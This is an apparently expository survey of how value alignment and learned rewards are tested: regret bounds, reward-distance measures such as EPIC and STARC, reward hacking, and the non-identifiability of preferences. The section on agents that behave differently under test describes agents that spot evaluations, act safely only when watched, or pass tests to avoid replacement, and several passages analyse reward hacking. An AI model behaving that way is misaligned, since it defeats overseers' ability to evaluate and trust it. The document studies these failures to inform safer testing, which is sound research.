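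A human who can state a reward may still state the wrong one. *Goal Alignment* (2023) traces misspecified goals to differences between what the human and the agent believe about the task. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats a stated reward as evidence of the behaviour the person expected. For example, someone who rewards a robot each time it finishes cleaning expects a clean floor, and may not know that the robot can empty its own bag. A test based on that reward would pass a robot that dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. The agent could try to infer the person's expectations, but *Expectation Alignment* notes that they aren't directly available and that estimating them requires a model of the person.

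A person's trust in an agent after using it for a while cannot replace a test of alignment. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a robot advises a simulated person on whether to use an armoured robot when searching buildings for threats. The armour prevents injury but takes time to deploy. When the person and the adviser weighed safety and time differently, trust collapsed if threats were common but stayed high if they were rare. Trust could also be low when both weighed them the same way. If both were extremely cautious, the person often saw the armoured robot used where there was no threat and trusted the adviser less as a result, even though the advice was right on average.

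### Letting the agent estimate its own regret

An agent that learns from demonstrations could also check whether it has seen enough of them. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the demonstrations D as sufficient when

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α,

so with α = 0.95 the agent must be 95% sure that its regret is within the tolerance.

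They express regret as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random, so the tolerance doesn't depend on the reward scale. From a dirty room, acting at random is worth 3.24 and the best policy 6.3, a gap of 3.06. The dithering agent's regret is 19% of the gap, and the idle agent's is 206% because never cleaning is worse than acting at random. But the measure depends on how bad random behaviour is. If random actions could flood the house, the gap would be enormous and both agents would look close to perfect.

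The agent doesn't know the true reward, so it samples many candidate rewards from its beliefs and computes its regret under each. It then takes a high percentile of the results, with a margin for sampling error, as an upper bound on its true regret. In 5 × 5 gridworlds with four features, these bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations and were almost always at least as high as the true regret. Trinh and colleagues argue that this saves people from guessing when a robot has learned enough. The bound doesn't replace an outside test, because it assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and a reward that is linear in known features, and the agent could be very confident and wrong if either assumption fails.

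### Two questions for every environment

All the tests so far apply to one environment or a fixed set of them. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can sometimes verify alignment across infinitely many environments. Their proof starts from a lemma about rewards that are close together.

Suppose the agent's reward differs from the human's by at most d in every state.

1. The value of any policy under one reward is within d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ) of its value under the other.
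2. So the human's best policy loses at most d/(1 − γ) when one switches from the human's reward to the agent's.
3. Under the agent's reward, the agent's own policy is at least as good as the human's best.
4. Switching back to the human's reward costs the agent's policy at most another d/(1 − γ).

The agent's regret is therefore at most 2d/(1 − γ), which is within ε if d ≤ ε(1 − γ)/2. The derivation doesn't use actions or transitions, so the bound holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor.

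For ε = 1, the two rewards can differ by up to 0.05 per state at a discount factor of 0.9, but only by up to 0.005 at 0.99. The agent's regret can come close to ε. Suppose the human's rewards for two states are 0.1 and 0, and the agent's reward is 0.05 for both. The agent is indifferent between the states, so it may stay in the worse one forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, its regret is then 0.9, just under the limit of 1.

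To avoid the scaling problem, the proof rescales both rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the room, vacuuming becomes 0, dirty becomes 2/3 and clean becomes 1. The tolerance is also in rescaled units. The room's original rewards span 3, so a tolerance of 1 after rescaling equals 3 on the original scale.

The tester can't see the agent's reward, but can compare it with the human's by offering the agent gambles. In each of two specially built environments, an agent in any state other than the best or the worst can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to one of those two. With a rescaled tolerance of 1 and γ = 0.9, the gamble from a dirty room in the first environment leads to a clean room with probability 0.617 and to endless vacuuming otherwise, and the human would rather stay. In the second environment, the probability of a clean room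 is 0.717, and the human would rather gamble. An agent that makes the same choices must have a rescaled reward between 0.617 and 0.717 for a dirty room, which is within 0.05 of the human's.

This test is more demanding than the one for the room alone. An agent that ignores noise, with weights of (0, 0, 1), passed the earlier test but would fail this one because it would take the gamble in both environments. It should fail, because if it ever had to choose between a dirty room and endless vacuuming, it would be indifferent, whereas the human would have a preference.

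According to the theorem, this two-query test determines ε-value alignment for a rational agent in all environments that share the human's reward and the set of states. But each query requires the agent's entire policy, so on Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 squares, two queries would mean 32,764 separate choices. Two queries is still remarkably few, because an earlier method by Amin and Singh for learning an agent's reward in this way, rather than checking it, needs more queries as the number of states or the required precision grows.

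The proof has some gaps. It divides by the range of the agent's rewards, so it doesn't cover an agent whose reward is the same everywhere. Such an agent is indifferent in both environments and could give all the right answers by luck. The theorem also allows the discount factor to vary, but the tester has to choose a single value when setting the gambles. An agent that passes with differences of 0.05 could have a regret of up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the tester needs to know the highest discount factor in advance.

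Failing the test doesn't prove misalignment either. An agent with a rescaled reward of 0.6 for a dirty room would take the gamble at 0.617 and fail the test. If its other rewards match the human's, its regret can't exceed 0.67 in any environment at γ = 0.9, which is within the tolerance of 1.

In practice, the biggest obstacle is that the theorem requires a tester who knows the human's reward in every state and can connect any state to the best and worst ones with exactly the right probabilities. A tester could do this in a simulator, but it would be very hard in a real house.

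### How the cost of checking grows

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. There are N parties and M tasks, and each task has a function that scores its states from 0 to 1. The parties exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for every task are within ε of each other. Unlike the players in CIRL, the parties don't need to start with the same prior.

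Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, N parties must exchange at least on the order of M · N² · log(1/ε) bits to agree to within ε on M tasks, even if they are fully rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people will have to agree on a short list of values.

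The bound supports that conclusion only if the full list is enormous. For one human, one agent, 100 tasks and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 2,700 bits, ignoring an unknown constant. The number of states may be a more serious problem. The number of messages that Nayebi's general method needs to reach agreement grows in proportion to the number of states, and he shows that a broad class of methods can't avoid this growth. A world described by 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion states. The two-query test has a similar problem, because each answer covers every state. Nayebi also only requires the parties to agree about the scores, and an agent could agree with a human about how good every outcome is and still not act accordingly.

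Testing a random sample of states takes less work, but it tends to miss rare ones. If a dangerous state comes up once in 10,000 draws, 1,000 random checks have about a 90% chance of missing it. Nayebi argues that some reward hacking is therefore inevitable in large state spaces, and that oversight should concentrate on the cases that matter most for safety. The critical-states heuristic follows the same idea, but the tester must know in advance where mistakes would do serious harm.

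Inspecting an agent's internals can also take a lot of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, and that verification is even harder (EXPSPACE-complete) for one class of transformers, the architecture behind language models. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to check.

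### Agents that behave differently under test

All these tests assume that the agent would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that no analysis of a finite test's results can distinguish two policies that differ only in ways the test cannot observe, because both produce the same results with the same probabilities. He is mainly concerned with agents that can detect signs of a test. In his example, an agent crosses a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. The agent takes the safe route when it sees guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when it doesn't, so it passes every test.

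The rationality assumption alone does not let the tester generalise from a few answers. As Brown and colleagues note, every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward, so the assumption rules out no policy. A test can generalise only if the agent has a single informative reward that is built from features the tester knows about and governs the agent's behaviour everywhere.

Suppose an agent cleans the room only when a camera is on. If the tester's description of the room leaves out the camera, the agent seems to act differently in the same state, which only a reward that makes it indifferent between those actions could explain. Once the description includes the camera, the agent can be perfectly rational, with a reward for clean floors on camera. A tester who could read the agent's weights would find the problem, but one who only watches the agent never sees what it does with the camera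 off.

An agent with the same reward on and off camera can also mislead the tester. If failing the test means being replaced, the agent that minds noise may still have reason to clean during the test, because cleaning now lets it avoid noise later. It is still rational, but it is choosing between passing and failing, while the tester's inequalities assume it is choosing between a clean room and a quiet one.

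Some evidence suggests that information about tests affects how real systems behave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment in which language models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to comply when the signs of an evaluation were explicit and to behave differently when they were only implicit. This result shows that such a policy is possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

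Alignment tests are more reliable when the agent finds them harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro shows that if an agent is equally likely to be in a test or in real use, the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two by at most √(2I), where I is the information the agent has about which one it is in, measured in nats. Complete certainty corresponds to about 0.69 nats, so the bound then allows any difference. At 0.005 nats, the difference can be at most 10 percentage points. This bound is loose for rare mistakes. Santos-Grueiro derives it from a tighter bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Under the tighter bound, an agent that never errs in tests and has 0.005 nats of information could err at most about 1.4% of the time in real use.

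## Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

A developer who has learned a reward function from people's choices may want to know how good it is before they have a finished agent to test. The usual method is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that if the agent does badly, the training may be at fault rather than the reward. An agent with a bad reward can also behave well in one environment, as the broom example showed.

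Gleave and colleagues instead propose measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one directly. This requires the true reward, so the method suits benchmarks, where researchers usually have it. When the true reward isn't available, they suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right. That reasoning fails if all the methods make the same mistake about people.

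### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

A useful distance should be zero between two rewards that rank every policy in the same order, however different their numbers are. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) relies on a theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

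Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the vacuuming example, let the potentials be 0 for dirty, 10 for vacuuming and 20 for clean, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty to dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
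| Dirty to vacuuming | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Vacuuming to dirty | −2 | −10 | −12 |
| Vacuuming to clean | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Clean to clean | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Under the shaped reward, always working from a dirty room is worth 9 + 0.9 × 6 − 0.81 × 10 = 6.3, exactly as before, even though the reward now penalizes a clean room by 1 per step. Along any sequence of states, the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on leaving, so only the potential of the first state remains. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy that starts in the same state by the same amount.

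The deductions are essential. Without them, the bonuses of 9 and 8 for progress would make repeatedly starting to vacuum and giving up worth 37.9, more than the 22.5 for finishing the job.

Redistribution over next states matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an old vacuum cleaner works 80% of the time. A reward of −2 per attempt is equivalent to 0 for a success and −10 for a failure, because both average −2 per attempt. With a cleaner that works only half the time, the second version would average −5. Redistribution is therefore harmless only for particular transition probabilities, whereas scaling and shaping are harmless in every environment. Redistribution also covers any change to the reward for an impossible step, such as a dirty room becoming clean at once.

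Numerical distance does not reflect any of this. The human's rewards of (0, −2, 1) are 221 away from the same rewards multiplied by 100, although both give the same ranking of policies. The rewards (0, −0.02, 0.01) and (0, 0.02, −0.01) are only 0.045 apart, but they rank policies in opposite orders. The lemma behind the two-query test, which limits regret when two rewards are close in every state, still holds for this second pair, but it is not very informative because even the worst policy has a small regret when the rewards are this small.

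### EPIC: comparing rewards without an environment

Gleave and colleagues call their distance Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes any potential shaping by converting each reward to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. Computing the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a "coverage distribution" of transitions then removes the effect of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

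If the three states of the room are equally likely, the human's canonical reward is 0.3 for a step that ends in a dirty room, −1.5 for one that ends in vacuuming and 1.2 for one that ends in a clean room. The shaped reward has the same canonical values, so its distance from the original is 0.

EPIC doesn't account for how the room works, so it can assign a larger distance to a reward error that causes no regret than to one that causes a lot. Two agents from the exact test show this. The agent that ignores noise has rewards of (0, 0, 1) and an EPIC distance of 0.35 from the human's reward, but it has no regret in this room. The agent that hates noise has rewards of (0, −10, 1) and a distance of only 0.13, but it leaves the floor dirty and has a regret of 6.3.

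In return, the distance comes with a guarantee that covers environments nobody has seen yet. If an agent optimises R_B instead of the true reward R_A, its regret is at most

16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

The factor K limits how many times more often either optimal policy can make a transition than that transition occurs under the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as |S|²|A|, which is 18 for the room. With K = 18 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2,880 times the distance times the size of the reward. No policy in the room can lose more than about 16, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is well below 0.01.

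Gleave and colleagues also show that no distance can give a lower limit on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good, and even an agent with the opposite reward has no regret.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the canonical form uses random combinations of states and actions, including many that never appeared in the data. A learned reward may be badly inaccurate for those combinations, which distorts the comparison. The paper's own distance, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues reply in *STARC* that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect DARD, and that DARD has no proven limit on regret.

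### STARC: sound and complete distances

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances for one known environment. Its canonical form removes redistribution as well as shaping. One way to compute it is to pick any fixed policy π and replace the reward by

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The next step is to divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters, and the last is to measure an ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards.

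Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on regret. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy under the true reward R₁ and J₂(π) its value under the learned reward R₂. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left-hand side is what the human loses when the agent switches from π₁ to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The range from the best to the worst policy puts this loss in proportion. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some permitted switch loses at least

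L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The definition also requires two rewards to have a distance of 0 if all policies are equally good under each of them. If a distance is sound, a small value guarantees low worst-case regret, and if it is also complete, low worst-case regret requires a small value. Every STARC distance has both properties, and any other distance with both differs from it by at most constant factors.

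These bounds apply to every switch between policies, including those an agent might make partway through training. This notion of regret is wider than the one in the definition of alignment, and it gives different results for the two noise-related agents. The table uses Euclidean lengths and the random policy for π, so the STARC distance is between 0 and 2. The agent starts in a dirty room.

| Agent's rewards | Regret once optimal | Worst-case regret, share of range | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
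|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), ignores noise | 0 | 60% | 0.35 | 0.195 |
| (0, −10, 1), hates noise | 6.3 | 41% | 0.13 | 0.198 |

The agent that ignores noise gets 0 both from leaving the room dirty and from endlessly starting to vacuum and giving up. Switching from the first to the second would leave the human 9.5 worse off, which is 60% of the range. A fully trained agent would do neither, which is why it passed the exact test. That test checks only whether the agent's optimal policies are also optimal for the human, whereas a STARC distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way. STARC may therefore be too strict for a developer who can count on finishing the optimisation.

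A loss of 60% at a distance of 0.195 means that the constant U is at least 3.1 in this room, so guaranteeing a worst-case regret below 5% would require a distance of 0.016 or less.

EPIC isn't sound in this sense. Two rewards can both give a huge bonus for a dirty room becoming clean at once, which can't happen, and disagree completely about every transition that can. The shared bonus dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0 even though the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. EPIC's own bound still holds because it is proportional to ‖R_A‖₂, which the bonus makes very large.

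Skalse and colleagues measured how well 223 distances between rewards tracked the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Changing how EPIC measures length lowered the correlation to 0.052 in one variant.

For large environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. Their estimates ranked the rewards sensibly, but the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only increase the total. An estimate this far off is good enough for comparing two learned rewards, but it can't be used in the regret bound to certify either of them.

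### When a small average error hides a large one

A simpler check is to measure the learned reward's average error on held-out data. This can be misleading because the agent will later choose its own actions, which may not resemble those in the data.

Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 steps taken by a robot in someone's home. The floor was clean in 499 steps and dirty in 500, and the robot set off the smoke alarm in one. The human's reward is 1 for a clean floor, 0 for a dirty floor and −10 for the alarm. The learned reward is right about the floor but gives 2 for the alarm, so its average error is only 12/1,000 = 0.012. But if the robot can set off the alarm at any step, its best policy under the learned reward is to do so forever. The human then gets −10 per step instead of 1, which is a regret of 110 at γ = 0.9. The average error on the steps the robot now takes is 12.

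An error of size m on a kind of step that makes up a fraction p of the data adds only m × p to the average. The average error can therefore be e even when the error on that kind of step is as large as e/p. If the data include every kind of step, a low enough average does limit regret, because it limits the error on each kind, but the average may have to be extremely low. On a grid of 16,384 equally common squares, keeping regret within 1 at γ = 0.9 by this argument requires an error of at most 0.05 on each square, and so an average error of at most about 0.000003. Whatever threshold a developer sets in advance, the harmful step could be so rare that the average error stays below the threshold.

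### Proxies that can't be hacked

A developer might instead ask for a proxy that is safe to optimise by any amount. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement under the proxy can make things worse under the true reward.

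Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the human. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores small differences in value can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) than for the kitchen.

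The safe cases disappear once the robot can randomise. Under the proxy for the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9. But the second is worth more to the human, 1.9 compared with 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

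A policy's value is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. We can therefore picture policies as points in a solid region, and each reward as the direction in which value rises. If two rewards' directions differ at all, some small change of policy raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent this. With a finite set of policies, however, some nontrivial pair of rewards is always unhackable, meaning that no switch between policies in the set raises value under one and lowers it under the other.

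Skalse and colleagues note that unhackability and ε-value alignment are separate properties, as the vacuuming agents show. A reward of zero everywhere is unhackable with respect to any other reward, but the idle agent, which never cleans, is optimal under it. The agent that ignores noise has no regret once it acts optimally, but its reward is hackable. It prefers starting to vacuum and finishing one time in ten to leaving the room dirty, although this lowers the value for the human from 0 to −3.65.

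Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better used as aids to finding a policy than as targets to optimise, though they admit that their strict definition weakens the argument. A hackable proxy may not cause harm, since the agent may never switch to a policy that scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies: a reference policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward. The learned reward then counts as hackable only if the optimised agent does worse than the reference under the true reward.

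### Proxies that are good enough for ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that unhackability rules out nearly every proxy anyone would use. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true objective under some familiar pattern of behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

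They therefore start from a base policy, such as a model of typical drivers. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never plausible proxies, such as the exact opposite of the true reward.

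The smoke alarm example clearly meets this definition. Over the 1,000 recorded steps, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.78 with the human's reward, but optimising it lowers the human's average reward from 0.489 to −10 per step.

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty as the agent moves away from the base policy. The penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence, χ², between the two policies' visits to states and actions, which becomes very large if the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does. The logic follows from the definition of correlation. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has a variance of 1 − r² in standardised units, and a change of policy can inflate this part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). So, with both gains in standard deviations,

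true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

An agent that always keeps the floor clean has a proxy gain of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.63. The bound guarantees the human at least 0.28 more reward per step than in the records, and the actual increase is 0.51. For the agent that always sounds the alarm, the proxy gain is 2.99 and the penalty is 19.9, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of penalty in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback. In each case the proxy and true rewards were correlated under the base policy, and optimising the proxy alone broke the correlation and gave worse results than the base policy. With the penalty, agents improved on the base policy. This penalty generally worked better than the one usually used to train language models, which compares the probabilities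 of actions but not the states they lead to.

However, the definition sets a modest standard. If the base policy is poor, an agent can do slightly better than it and still have large regret. The guarantee also depends on r, and measuring r requires comparing the proxy with the true reward.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

How serious a small error is depends on where it falls. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a common kind, in which the learned reward pays for being on the way to a goal as well as for reaching it. In their terms, a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

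(1 − β)r + βV*,

where r is the true reward, V* is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1.

The example has three states, and a policy's value is its average reward per step. The agent usually waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The table uses M = 20 and ε = 0.01.

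| State | True reward | Value relative to common state | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The best policy keeps moving and earns 0.19 per step on average. Under the proxy, moving earns 0.21, but staying at the instrumental goal forever earns 0.96. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays there, which gives the human −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, this happens for any β above about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that it also happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough.

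With uniform coverage, the EPIC distance between the true reward and this proxy is only about 0.04. The two rewards are nearly the same numerically, but the error is in a state where the agent can stay indefinitely, while the real reward is available only rarely. Potential shaping with V* would have avoided the problem because it subtracts a state's value when the agent leaves, and so gives no extra reward for going in circles or standing still.

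The way people answer questions can cause reward to be confused with value. Someone comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but standard reward learning assumes that they counted only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant if the clips are single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

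They cite an agent that was trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed to the top of a ladder on its way to a key and stayed there. This behavior fits their explanation well, but their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They also say that real learned rewards probably won't be exact mixtures of reward and value, so it is an open question how often the problem is severe in practice.

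### Can a proxy condition exclude catastrophe?

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether any realistic standard of closeness can rule out the worst outcomes. In their model, f(x) is the value of world state x to humans and g(x) is its value to the agent. Training guarantees that g meets some "proxy condition", and the agent then optimises the world for g with ever greater power. They call g η-catastrophic if, in the limit, expected human value is at most η for every starting distribution and every method of optimisation. If η is the lowest value any state can have, they call g catastrophic.

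Their first condition applies to a finite world, with values from 0 to 1. The agent may disagree with humans about at most a fraction β of the states. If humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic g can meet this condition whenever β allows even one disagreement, meaning β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with humans about three of the four settings, which they value at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but it gives a value of 1 to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so an agent could meet the condition with an error rate of one in a million and still aim for a crash.

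If humans do consider some states perfect, the agent has to be wrong about all of them and at least one other state. The threshold for β rises to one more than the number of perfect states, divided by the total number of states (provided f takes at least three values). An agent is therefore safer to deploy if many outcomes would completely satisfy people.

The second condition applies to a continuous world, in which states are points in [0, 1]ⁿ and both value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. It requires that, for a state drawn from some probability density, g differs from f by more than α with probability below β. A catastrophic g exists for every f and for all α and β between 0 and 1 (Theorem 5.1 of the paper). The construction adds a thin spike to f at its worst point, so that the agent prefers this point to all others. The spike can be made narrow enough to satisfy any β.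 If g were instead within α of f in every state, humans would lose at most 2α in value when the agent optimised g.

The third condition allows no missing values. Human value depends on a list of attributes, such as the number of meals a restaurant serves and how satisfied its customers are, and increases with each. The agent's value increases with each of them too, but it may trade them off differently. If the feasible combinations are bounded, an η-catastrophic g exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to humans. (The frontier consists of the combinations where no attribute can rise without another falling.)

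Suppose, for instance, that the feasible combinations of two non-negative attributes, a and b, are those with a² + b² ≤ 1, and that humans value 2a + b. The best point for humans is worth 2.24 to them, and an agent that maximises a + 2b gives them 1.79. The worst point on the frontier, with a = 0 and b = 1, is worth 1, so an agent that cares about both attributes could give humans as little as 45% of the best outcome, but no less. Total catastrophe requires an unusually shaped set of possibilities, in which some point is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other point.

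These theorems assume unlimited optimisation, and Cross and colleagues take them as a reason to consider designs that limit it. Quantilizers, for example, choose from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best. The theorems establish only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues describe the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect that under a strong condition the most natural proxies will be well aligned. To say how likely a catastrophic proxy is, they would need a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces. An obvious candidate is a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability it gives to any one function depends on the language used to measure simplicity, so the answer would depend on further assumptions about the training process.

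## What must be known about the human before the reward can be learned

A learned reward can come close to the true one only if the evidence supports the true one. Most of the evidence is behaviour, which depends on how people make decisions as well as on what they want. Someone who leaves the floor dirty may not mind dirt, or may mind it a lot but keep putting off vacuuming. To tell the two apart, an observer has to assume something about how the person makes decisions.

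### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much an observer could learn without any such assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and limitations. The observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

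Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose a person always vacuums until the room is clean. The obvious explanation is that they maximise their reward perfectly, and get 0 for a dirty room, −2 for vacuuming and 1 for a clean room. But they might instead minimise their reward perfectly, and get 0, 2 and −1.

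| Policy, starting from a dirty room | Value under (0, −2, 1) | Value under (0, 2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 6.3 | −6.3 |
| Always rest | 0 | 0 |
| Start vacuuming, give up, repeat | −9.5 | 9.5 |

Reversing the rewards reverses the sign of every value, so the policy with the highest value in one column has the lowest in the other. The maximiser and the minimiser act alike in every environment, so watching them elsewhere wouldn't help tell them apart. If the first explanation is true and an agent adopts the second, it will maximise the opposite reward by forever starting to vacuum and giving up. Its regret is 6.3 + 9.5 = 15.8, the highest possible when starting from a dirty room.

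A policy worth J under the first reward has a regret of 6.3 − J if that reward is the true one and 9.5 + J if the opposite reward is. The two regrets always add up to 15.8, so hedging can reduce the larger one, but never below 7.9. More generally, whatever the agent does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Everitt and colleagues.

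A preference for simple explanations gives observers little reason to favour the maximiser over the minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Adding two minus signs to a program for the maximiser turns it into a program for the minimiser, so the two are about equally simple.

The simplest pairs of planner and reward are useless. One combines a reward of 0 everywhere with a planner that always outputs the person's policy π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. An agent that learned this second reward would copy the person, mistakes included, because it would count everything they did as exactly what they wanted. Any pair that fits the person's behavior can be used to compute π, so none can be much shorter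 than π. These two add only a few lines to π, so they are close to the minimum length.

Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the pair most people would consider correct is longer than the useless ones. Their evidence is the amount of detail a realistic planner needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of each such effect. The argument about the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

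People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. So the theorem shows that reward learning has to start from an assumption about people that their behaviour can't confirm, not that it is impossible. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, and it rules out the minimiser immediately.

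### What each kind of behaviour leaves open

Even with a correct planner, some ambiguity about the reward remains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much for the three standard models of behaviour, which are perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. In the last of these, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, so they may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections they could miss.

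| Assumption about the person | What their complete policy reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the reward | Every reward function |
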